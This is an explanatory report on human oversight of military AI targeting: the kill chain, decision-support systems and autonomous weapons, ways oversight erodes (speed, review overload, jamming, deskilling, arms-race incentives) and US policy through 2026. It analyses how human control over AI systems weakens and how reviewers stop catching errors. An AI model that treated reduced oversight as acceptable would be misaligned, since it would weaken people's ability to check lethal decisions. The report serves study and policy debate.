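# Human oversight of military AI: how far it is weakening, and how countries compare

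## What it means for a person to oversee a military AI system

Human oversight of military AI means keeping people in charge of military software that helps find targets, recommends strikes and guides weapons. These systems range from programs that sort drone video to munitions that pick out a target on their own. Most governments say that people remain responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about what those people must know or do. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 said that AI targeting may move too fast for people to check, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

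### One strike, step by step

The targeting cycle is the sequence by which a force finds, identifies, selects, approves, strikes and assesses a target. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the fast version, which soldiers call the kill chain, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A force would use this version if, for example, a truck carrying rockets drove out of a wood and parked at the edge of a village.

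A drone films the truck, and an image-recognition program marks it as a possible launcher. A commander has already decided which kinds of target matter, and staff have pointed the drone at this area. An analyst can still dismiss the mark. To "fix" the target, staff then establish what the truck is and exactly where it stands, and software can combine the video, radar and intercepted radio traffic into one entry on a map. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type it is; and, where possible, what it is about to do. An image classifier can help identify the type but is much less useful for judging intent. A person who looks for longer may also see that the apparent rockets are drainpipes.

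Software can follow the truck as it moves, while a person decides whether to assign a second drone. If the cameras lose the truck, staff have to go back a step or two. In the "target" step, which can take the longest, staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to the village, check the list of places they may not strike and ask for approval. Computers have helped with this step for years. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes one program that matches weapons to targets and another that estimates collateral damage. A person also has the widest choice at this step. The officer can refuse, ask for another look, pick a smaller weapon or wait until the truck leaves the village.

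In the "engage" step an officer confirms that the truck is hostile and sends the order to whoever operates the weapon. After launch, the only choice left is whether to call off the strike, if the weapon allows that. Software can then compare pictures taken before and after the strike, and people judge whether it worked, whether it hurt anyone else and whether to fire again.

A surprise target like the truck may leave only minutes for all of this. For targets known in advance, Air Force planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead. NATO's version of that slower process has six phases, and as Ekelhof describes it, nobody launches a weapon until the fifth. By then political leaders have approved broad sets of targets, analysts have built files on individual ones, and a commander has approved a list with legal and political advisers present. The steps can also merge. The Air Force notes that when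 an armed drone detects the target itself, its crew may find and fix it almost at once and then strike without a lengthy approval process.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

The program that marked the truck is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions but leaves the order to strike to a person. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) divides such systems into those that organise and display data, those that predict (for example, whether a person has links to an armed group) and those that recommend a course of action. US forces use one such system, the Maven Smart System, in every regional command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

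An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radar reflections, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the outline of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object triggers the strike. An autonomous weapon does not need AI. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, though the US defence department excludes them from its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09.

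People in this field describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of decisions. A person in the loop approves each strike, a person on the loop watches and can stop it, and a person out of the loop does neither once the weapon is activated. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these positions to the official US categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

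The boundary of "in the loop" can be unclear because the US category also covers weapons that engage a "specific target group" chosen by an operator. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a person still selected the targets.

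The same weapon can be used with a person in the loop or on the loop. Anduril, a US arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, according to Just Security, which puts the person in the loop. The Patriot missile battery, the Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome can all run in a fully automated mode against incoming missiles, Ekelhof notes. An armed force can therefore move a person from in the loop to on the loop with an order or a switch, and someone who inspects the weapon from outside will not see the difference.

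### Holding authority and being able to use it

Formal oversight means that a person has the authority to approve or stop a strike, whether or not they can use it well. Effective oversight means that this person has the time, information, skill and authority to change the outcome. An officer who gets ten seconds, a cropped picture of a truck and a confidence score has formal oversight but little effective oversight. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that people in this position may become "rubber stamps", and they stress that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement.

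Oversight also depends heavily on work that the approving officer never sees. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If software selects which of 5,000 vehicles appear on the officer's screen, the officer can reject a bad candidate but cannot notice a better one that was left out, or easily find errors in the underlying data.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security" and can make accidents more likely. Her example is that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. This shows that hands-on control is sometimes worse than supervision, but engineers can work out the best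 launch angle in advance. Whether a truck near a village is a lawful target depends on facts that may change while the weapon is in the air, and the ICRC maintains that the laws of war require human judgement of that kind of context.

### Two rival standards

Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", the standard that people keep real control over each use of force. Its weak point is that, as Ekelhof found, there is no agreement on whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets) or each individual attack. There is also no settled threshold for "meaningful". Most accept that it requires more than a chance to abort at the last moment, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) note in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, but that rules out only the weakest reading.

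The United States instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of war and even the function within one weapon. The standard covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not require manual control or approval of each strike. The wording alone sets no minimum level, and the armed force that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

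Some wordings combine language from both camps. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's defence ministry has written of "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement".

The differences in vocabulary reflect a real disagreement about whether a decision made before a weapon is activated can count as control over a later strike. Roorda (2015) argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* that it can. A force may, on this view, lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, provided that people decide when and how to use them under the conditions at the time. The ICRC agrees that the decisive assessment comes before activation, but draws the stricter conclusion that users must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. They can do this only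 under tight limits on targets, place and time. A radar-hunting missile active for ten minutes over open sea might pass that test, but the same missile active for six hours over a city would probably fail it, even though the user activated it in the same way.

### How erosion would show

Neither standard yields a number, so the two cannot settle whether oversight is getting weaker. Five observable things come closer.

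| Measure | Sign of weaker oversight | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts an action | Software starts it and a person may veto it | Published policy, makers' descriptions |
| Time spent per decision | Minutes become seconds although the threat is no faster | Occasional interviews and leaks |
| Share of recommendations overruled | Rejections fall while the software's error rate does not | Very little |
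| Targets or weapons per person | Each person answers for more of them | Totals of targets, seldom staff numbers |
| Ability to cancel after launch | Weapons fly on without a link or an abort command | Makers' descriptions, wreckage |

US targeting doctrine may change who starts an action. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026, according to internal documents that Bloomberg saw and that Amoussou (2026) summarised in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), relays the reported wording: people initiate actions under present rules, but the military may later move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The software firm SoftwareSeni, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, says this change has already happened. The wording Sputnik relays does not support that,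 and the Pentagon has not released the text.

The other measures mean little without a baseline. A missile heading for a ship leaves the crew only seconds to decide, so a short decision time is worrying mainly when the target would have allowed more. Even then, decision time is only loosely linked to decision quality. One targeting professional told Ekelhof that "more time has not always equated to greater success", but added that nearly any planner would want it. The ability to cancel an attack also needs a baseline, since artillery shells could never be recalled. The ICRC reports that operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. A drone that replaces a recallable missile but flies on after losing its signal would give operators less control.

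Overruling is the easiest of the five to misread. If staff accept 98 of every 100 recommendations, the software may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking. To tell which, we need to know how often the software is wrong. If 10 of the 100 recommendations are wrong, staff who reject only two have accepted at least eight wrong ones, and more if either of the two they rejected was right. If only one or two are wrong, accepting 98 may be reasonable.

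That is one reason oversight also includes work done long before and after a strike. The Congressional Research Service explains that US policy requires testers to check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts, and to test it again if machine learning or anything else changes how it operates. These tests measure the error rate and give operators a reason to trust the machine in some settings and doubt it in others. Investigations after strikes show whether the tests were right. Harm to civilians may not be visible from the air, as Ekelhof points out, so investigators may need people on the ground. A force that never sends them can keep believing its error rate is low even if it isn't.

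### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Written policies are good evidence of who formally holds authority but poor evidence of anything more. Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct what an operator saw and did second by second, but only for a small number of disasters. In experiments, researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how often people follow bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The volunteers, however, risk nothing. Accounts from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine come closest to practice, but they depend heavily on officials with a case to make and on anonymous soldiers. Simulations can cover decisions that nobody can study in the field, such as whether to use nuclear weapons, but their results depend on the scenarios their designers wrote.

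Secrecy limits what researchers can learn about how people oversee military AI. Ekelhof, who had access that few civilians have, joined targeting courses and wargames and talked to more than fifty practitioners. Nadibaidze and colleagues worked from public sources, and they caution that they could not independently verify at which stage of a strike a given system was used.

Official totals of targets hit are easier to find than records of how long an officer spent on each one. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, but an officer may have spent longer on each, because many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets months earlier. An outsider would need staff numbers and approval logs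 to work out the actual time, and the military holds those internally.

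## Why oversight might weaken in small steps

The claim that oversight is weakening rests partly on theory, because outsiders rarely see approval logs. In the usual version of the theory, people lose control through what *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, calls "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Each one saves some time or money, and no government ever chooses to hand lethal decisions to machines. At least five mechanisms could weaken oversight in this way, and any one of them can affect a force without the others.

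### Faster engagements

The simplest reason to take a person out of the loop is that the threat arrives too fast. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, then fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator certifies the target, usually in very little time. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a former operator who said this role "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre makes the same point about systems that shoot down rocket-propelled grenades just before they hit a vehicle. Few people object to automation here, because the target is a projectile and a delay could kill the crew.

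The harder cases are those where forces apply this reasoning to decisions with no such deadline. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the command that defends North America, told the US Senate in 2020 that the military should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. DiNapoli reports that he said this would let the military act "at the speed of relevance" while people kept the main ethical decisions. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) argues that fighting across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace already moves faster than people can think unaided. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that some Chinese scholars call the end point a "battlefield singularity", when war moves too fast for humans to control.

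Commanders often have to guess how much time they have to decide on a strike, since a truck parked by a village may stay for an hour or leave in two minutes. Assuming two minutes every time is defensible because mobile launchers do escape, but it means commanders often decide faster than they need to.

### More recommendations than people can check

Suppose eight reviewers at a headquarters each work a ten-hour shift every day. If software sends them 1,000 recommendations a day, they have 288 seconds, or nearly five minutes, for each. If a better version finds ten times as many candidates, they have about 29 seconds for each. Assume that 10 percent of recommendations are wrong at either volume, and that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation. Assume also that they catch 80 percent of the errors at the slower pace but only 20 percent at the faster one.

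| | 1,000 a day | 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 288 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 200 |
| Wrong approvals | 20 | 800 |
| Wrong share of approvals | 2.2% | 8.2% |

Wrong approvals rise fortyfold while the volume rises only tenfold, because reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. The reviewers might not notice this, since they now catch 200 errors a day instead of 80. Their rejection rate drops from 8 percent to 2 percent, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the software has improved.

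To get back to 288 seconds, the headquarters would need 80 reviewers. Or the developers could cut the software's error rate from 10 percent to about 2.7 percent, which would bring the share of approvals that are wrong back to 2.2 percent even at the hurried pace. Reviewers could also spend most of their time on the doubtful cases, if they could identify them. Software can attach a confidence score to each recommendation, but *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cautions that image classifiers sometimes report wrong answers with high confidence. The catch rates in this example are invented, and only experiments can show how steeply real ones fall.

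Military AI creates pressure to cut staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared that load equally, each decision would get 72 seconds. The smaller staff does not by itself prove that oversight is weaker, because much of the old work was collecting data and passing requests along by hand. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders impressed by such savings may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgement calls need.

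### Jammed links

An operator can stop a remote weapon only while the communications link works. In the Harvard International Review interview, Scharre describes a robotic aircraft in enemy airspace whose controller can no longer verify targets because the enemy has disrupted communications. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists narrow bandwidth, delays and unstable signals among the ordinary difficulties of using robots in war.

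Designers have to decide in advance what a remotely operated aircraft does when it loses its link to the operator. Turning back is the cautious choice, but it lets an enemy defeat a whole fleet with a jammer. The designers therefore let the aircraft finish a strike that the operator has already approved. Some targets drive away before the strike, so the next version searches the surrounding area for the same vehicle. A later version attacks any vehicle of that type. Each change fixes a failure that crews have complained about, but after the last one, no person chooses the particular target. Jamming is routine in Ukraine, so designers already face this choice.

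Hepworth and colleagues think armed forces should accept the move away from direct control and aim for "meaningful human command". Western armies already practise mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates make the local decisions. The analogy is useful, but mission command depends on trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues judge that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts. A lieutenant who loses radio contact can see that an order no longer makes sense and hold fire, but an aircraft will do so only if someone anticipated the circumstances and programmed it to.

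### Lost skill and growing dependence

People who rely on software may lose the skill they need to check it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who handed more of their thinking to AI tools had lower critical-thinking scores. This is a correlation, and weaker critical thinkers may use the tools more. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also worry that officers will stop double-checking reports because they assume the system has already done it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, argues that growing reliance weakens people's ability to think critically when they make decisions.

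Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because they knew what a good result looked like. Soldiers who had only seen the software's results would have had less to compare them with.

Dependence can also spread from one task to the next. Faster targeting means that artillery units run out of ammunition sooner, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose AI tools for resupply as well. They also propose them for air operations, where matching aircraft to targets now takes 12 to 18 hours and might take only a few with software, including time for people to review the result. Both ideas are sensible, but a force that adopts them may later have too few trained planners to do the work by hand when the software fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* goes further,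 arguing that at some point removing AI would itself endanger the country, so governments would have to keep it whatever they thought of the oversight.

### Choices made before the officer looks

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) say that by the time human review begins, early decision-support systems for intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the options people consider, though the paper gives no specific case. They also say that as autonomy increases, human judgement moves into system design and deliberation at the point of action disappears.

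The way a system presents an option can also affect what its operator decides. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* draws on psychological research in which people chose differently depending on whether they read about possible gains or possible losses. An alert that a launcher may escape in four minutes invites a different response from an alert that there are houses 200 metres away, even if both are true.

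More time does not solve this problem. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that oversight is plausible when people have their own sources of information, but may be illusory when they have only the information the machine has. If drainpipes on a truck look like rockets in a blurred image, the officer will probably make the same mistake as the software, even after looking for five minutes. A second drone filming from another angle would help far more. Without such a check, the likely result is someone who confirms an attack with little idea why the system proposed it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI, cites Bode and Watts, who studied air defence, for this point.

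### Rivalry as a two-state game

Armed forces could resist all of these pressures by hiring more reviewers or striking fewer targets, but many officials doubt that this is realistic. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said in 2016 that rivals would accept fewer constraints and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not follow suit. Scharre (2018) quotes the remark in a set of slides on autonomous weapons.

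In a simple game that illustrates the logic, two rival states each choose whether to keep careful review or cut it. Each cell gives State A's payoff, then State B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 4 by cutting its own review and 3 by keeping it. If B cuts review, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by keeping. A does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both cut review and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it.

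If the payoff for cutting review alone falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, A does better by keeping review when B keeps it, getting 3 instead of 2. It is then stable for both states to keep review, because neither gains by cutting it alone. It is also stable for both to cut it, because a state that keeps review while its rival cuts gets 1 instead of 2. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to keep review. If that probability is p, keeping review gives A an average payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, while cutting gives it 2 whatever B does. Keeping review is better when p is above one half. If the payoff for cutting alone were 2.5, p would have to be above two thirds, and at 3 or more a state would never do better by keeping review.

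The altered game resembles the Stag Hunt, based on Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but may each chase a rabbit if they distrust the others. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used both games to explain arms competition. He argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain less by exploiting the other side, lose less by being exploited, or have more reason to expect cooperation. He also cited a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian–Afghan border. The memorandum compared the results if Britain built a line, if Russia did and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would. Planners could make the same omission if they consider only what happens when a rival automates first.

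The dispute is therefore partly about whether removing review gives any advantage. It plainly can against incoming missiles. For planned strikes, it depends on what else is in short supply. Suppose the headquarters in the earlier example has 920 munitions a day. With careful review of 1,000 recommendations, it hits 900 real targets and wastes 20 munitions. If it instead draws 920 targets at random from the hurried list, it hits about 845 real targets and wastes 75 munitions, and some of those 75 may kill civilians. Cutting review has made this force weaker. The longer list would help only if the force had many more munitions, or if commanders could use the list to pick out much more valuable targets.

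Fear can lead states to cut human review even where they have little to gain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that, in cyber operations, worry about a rival's use of AI may speed up delegation to machines more than real advances in capability do. It adds that delegating higher-level decisions might not remove delays, because much of the time is spent working out what the people involved want.

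States also have little basis for estimating p, because they cannot see how carefully a rival reviews its strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring neutrons. No comparable test exists for AI. The game also leaves out other factors, including allies, domestic politics and the fact that states meet the same rivals year after year. Repetition matters because, as Jervis notes, defection is no longer the only rational choice when a Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated indefinitely. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* calls both games inadequate models of most international conflict. They can still show which factual question matters, but they cannot predict what any government will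 do.

### The case for control exercised in advance

The argument so far rests on the assumption that oversight happens mainly when someone approves a strike. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks that is the worst time to rely on human oversight. He argues that in combat the operator has no more information than the system, can process less of it, and is tired and under stress.

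Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. The van's route, timing and behaviour may give clues, but if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Someone must still weigh the risk of missing a real attacker against the risk of killing innocent people. Santoro wants military and political leaders to set that balance beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it does not depend on who is on shift. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, and would no longer be the main check on each strike.

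Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) extends the argument to weapons that nobody can call back. He describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander who knows this keeps it away from farms and building sites, or uses it at night when civilian machines are idle. The weapon's range, payload and shut-off timer further limit the possible damage. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that control over the policy loop is what counts. Soldiers already accept this for anti-tank mines and long-range artillery. A rule requiring direct control of every attack would also forbid many missile defences that few people want to ban.

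The review example supports this view up to a point. At 10,000 recommendations a day, halving the software's error rate would cut wrong approvals from 800 to 400. The hurried staff would have to triple their catch rate, from 20 percent to 60 percent, to achieve the same reduction through review alone. Engineers can also spend months improving the software, while a reviewer has 29 seconds for each recommendation.

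In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. DiNapoli recounts that the US Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. He concludes that talk of "the loop" draws attention away from designers and testers, and he favours meaningful human control at several stages.

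### Situations the designers did not foresee

Santoro has a good answer to the objection that nobody can write rules for everything that happens in war. He asks why one exhausted person with seconds to decide would do better in a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data.

Often that person would not, if they had to decide at once and knew only what the system knows. An operator with a few minutes can wait, ask for a second camera or call someone in the village. People can also notice that a case falls outside what the designers had in mind, as the soldiers did when the weather changed. Software is still poor at this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained to find tanks in Europe and then used in a desert. They say that militaries generally lack tools to detect such failures automatically or warn operators of them.

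Wood explicitly assumes that commanders act in good faith and know the weapon's limits, and that the weapon does not learn in the field. Even if all this is true, the facts can change. Suppose a commander sends the anti-tank weapon out at night because the bulldozers are parked. An hour later, shelling brings down an apartment block, and rescuers drive the bulldozers out to dig for survivors. The commander was careful and the weapon works as designed, but it may still attack the rescuers. An operator watching a video feed could stop it. Santoro's monitors might not, because they are looking for a pattern of faults and this is a single case. Without a live link, the best protection is a short time limit, such as the ICRC wants.

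Control in advance is even weaker against an enemy who looks for cases the designers missed. A bad setting also affects every weapon that shares the software, whereas one reviewer's lapse affects only the strikes that person reviews.

Responsibility does not automatically shift to the engineers and procurement officers who make decisions earlier in the process. Santoro says they should answer for negligence under the distinctions military law already draws between honest mistakes and recklessness. But after the McCain collision, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, while DiNapoli cites reporting that nobody who developed or deployed the steering system faced any known consequences.

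An armed force can demonstrate that oversight has moved. If it lets review time fall from 288 seconds to 29, it should be able to point to more rigorous testing of the software and tighter limits on where and for how long commanders may use it. Oversight has shrunk if review time falls and neither of these changes.

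## United States policy from 2012 to 2026

Since November 2012, the US defence department has governed autonomous weapons mainly through reviews, tests and training before a weapon is used. It has never required a person to approve each strike. Whether US oversight has weakened therefore depends on who must approve a weapon before troops receive it, and whether those people have the staff and information to reject it.

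### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The latest public version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by what the operator has chosen, regardless of how advanced the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, decide when to fire, and steer the weapon through the last stretch without an operator's signal. The directive calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if an operator can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

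A specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An aircraft that loses contact with its operator and then attacks any vehicle of the right model is therefore autonomous, even if the operator had one vehicle in mind. Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify because their status depends on how the crew fires them as well as on their design. They stay semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

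Most weapons need only the approvals of the ordinary purchasing process. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding.

| Weapon and use | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Not needed |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a staffed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or mass attack | Not needed if it targets only equipment |
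| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a drone or robotic vessel | Not needed if it targets only equipment |
| Autonomous system that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming | Not needed if it targets only equipment |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Needed twice |
| Approved weapon that now has substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets | Needed twice again |

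No exemption covers a weapon that selects people on its own, so it needs both approvals unless the department waives them.

If a company proposes a drone that searches ten square kilometres for rocket trucks for up to an hour, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before development. They must verify that the drone can stay within the area and time its commander intends, that it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot, and that its design accounts for the risk to farm trucks and anything else that is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. The drone needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. By then, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions,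 crews must have training that covers its limits, and the department must have a way to detect changes in the surroundings or data that could make it fail.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive both approvals in a case of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver does not cover the requirements for testing, training and legal review.

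### Why the directive does not put a person in the loop

The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon can meet this standard if a commander can sensibly decide where and when to send it, even if nobody sees the target before the strike. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

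Some of the directive's requirements are firmer. The controls must show trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do by itself, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. A weapon must stop or prompt the operator for input if it cannot keep to the intended time and area. However, the commander decides how wide those limits are, whereas the ICRC wants them tight.

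The directive is the best-known US rule on military autonomy, but it does not address hurried review. It applies only to weapons, so it does not cover decision-support systems such as the program that marked the truck at the edge of the village as a launcher. The missile that hits the truck is a weapon, but it is semi-autonomous because an officer chose the target, so it needs no senior approval. This is true even if the officer had ten seconds and accepted everything the software suggested.

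*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but it could overwhelm the three reviewers. The defence department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Only some of these uses help to choose targets, so a workable rule would have to single those out.

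### The 2023 revision

Horowitz called the 2023 version of the directive "not a major policy change", and the text mostly supports that. Under the 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out, an autonomous weapon acts without further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 definition uses only "operator". This edit is less significant than it looks, because the glossary defines an operator as a person, so a second AI system cannot fill the role.

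Other edits had more effect. The revision created a working group to support the senior reviews (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Its members come from the policy, legal, testing and AI offices, among others. The revision also required weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's 2020 ethical principles, which include being able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

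The 2023 version loosened the rules in two places. The 2012 version exempted supervised autonomous weapons from the senior reviews when they defended installations or vehicles with people in them, and the 2023 version extended this exemption to the defence of drones and robotic vessels. The 2023 version also dropped the requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not pick new targets if it lost its communications link. The practical effect of dropping it is probably small, since a drone built to pick new targets would have an autonomous mode and would need both senior reviews anyway.

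The Pentagon wrote these rules and can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. In the defence authorization acts for 2024, 2025 and 2026, Congress required only that the Pentagon keep it informed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must explain any change to the directive within 30 days, report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers. Each waiver notice must name the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, and may have a classified annex, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The defence committees can object or cut funds once notified, but the public may never learn that a waiver exists.

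### The January 2026 strategy

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). The administration has used "Department of War" as a second name for the defence department since September 2025. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, but it affects how the department might apply that directive.

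The most concrete change is a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. He said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

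The senior reviews and many of the tests in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so on a literal reading of the memorandum, the board could waive them. But the directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews, and the memorandum does not settle which text prevails. The law requires notice to Congress of waivers issued under the directive, but officials could argue that this requirement does not cover waivers from the board. This interpretation is based only on the two texts, not on what the board has done.

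Hegseth also wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. If thorough testing of decision-support software with a new model took longer than that, the department would have to miss the deadline or field the model before testing was finished. The directive requires weapons to be tested again after software changes. It has no such rule for programs that only recommend targets, although a new model may make mistakes that users have not learned to check for.

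The memorandum instructs officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects the mission. It contains no instruction to count wrong identifications or harm to civilians. Agent Network, one of its seven leading projects, will develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". As long as a person gives the order to strike, these agents remain decision support and do not need senior approval under the directive.

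Hegseth's general guidance on risk is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Programme managers can infer that the secretary would rather forgive imperfect alignment than delay, although the guidance does not itself change any approval requirement.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

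President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its attached guidance, which had banned some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for other high-impact uses. NSPM-11 called for a replacement governance policy within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. It also contains clauses on how much say AI suppliers have over government use.

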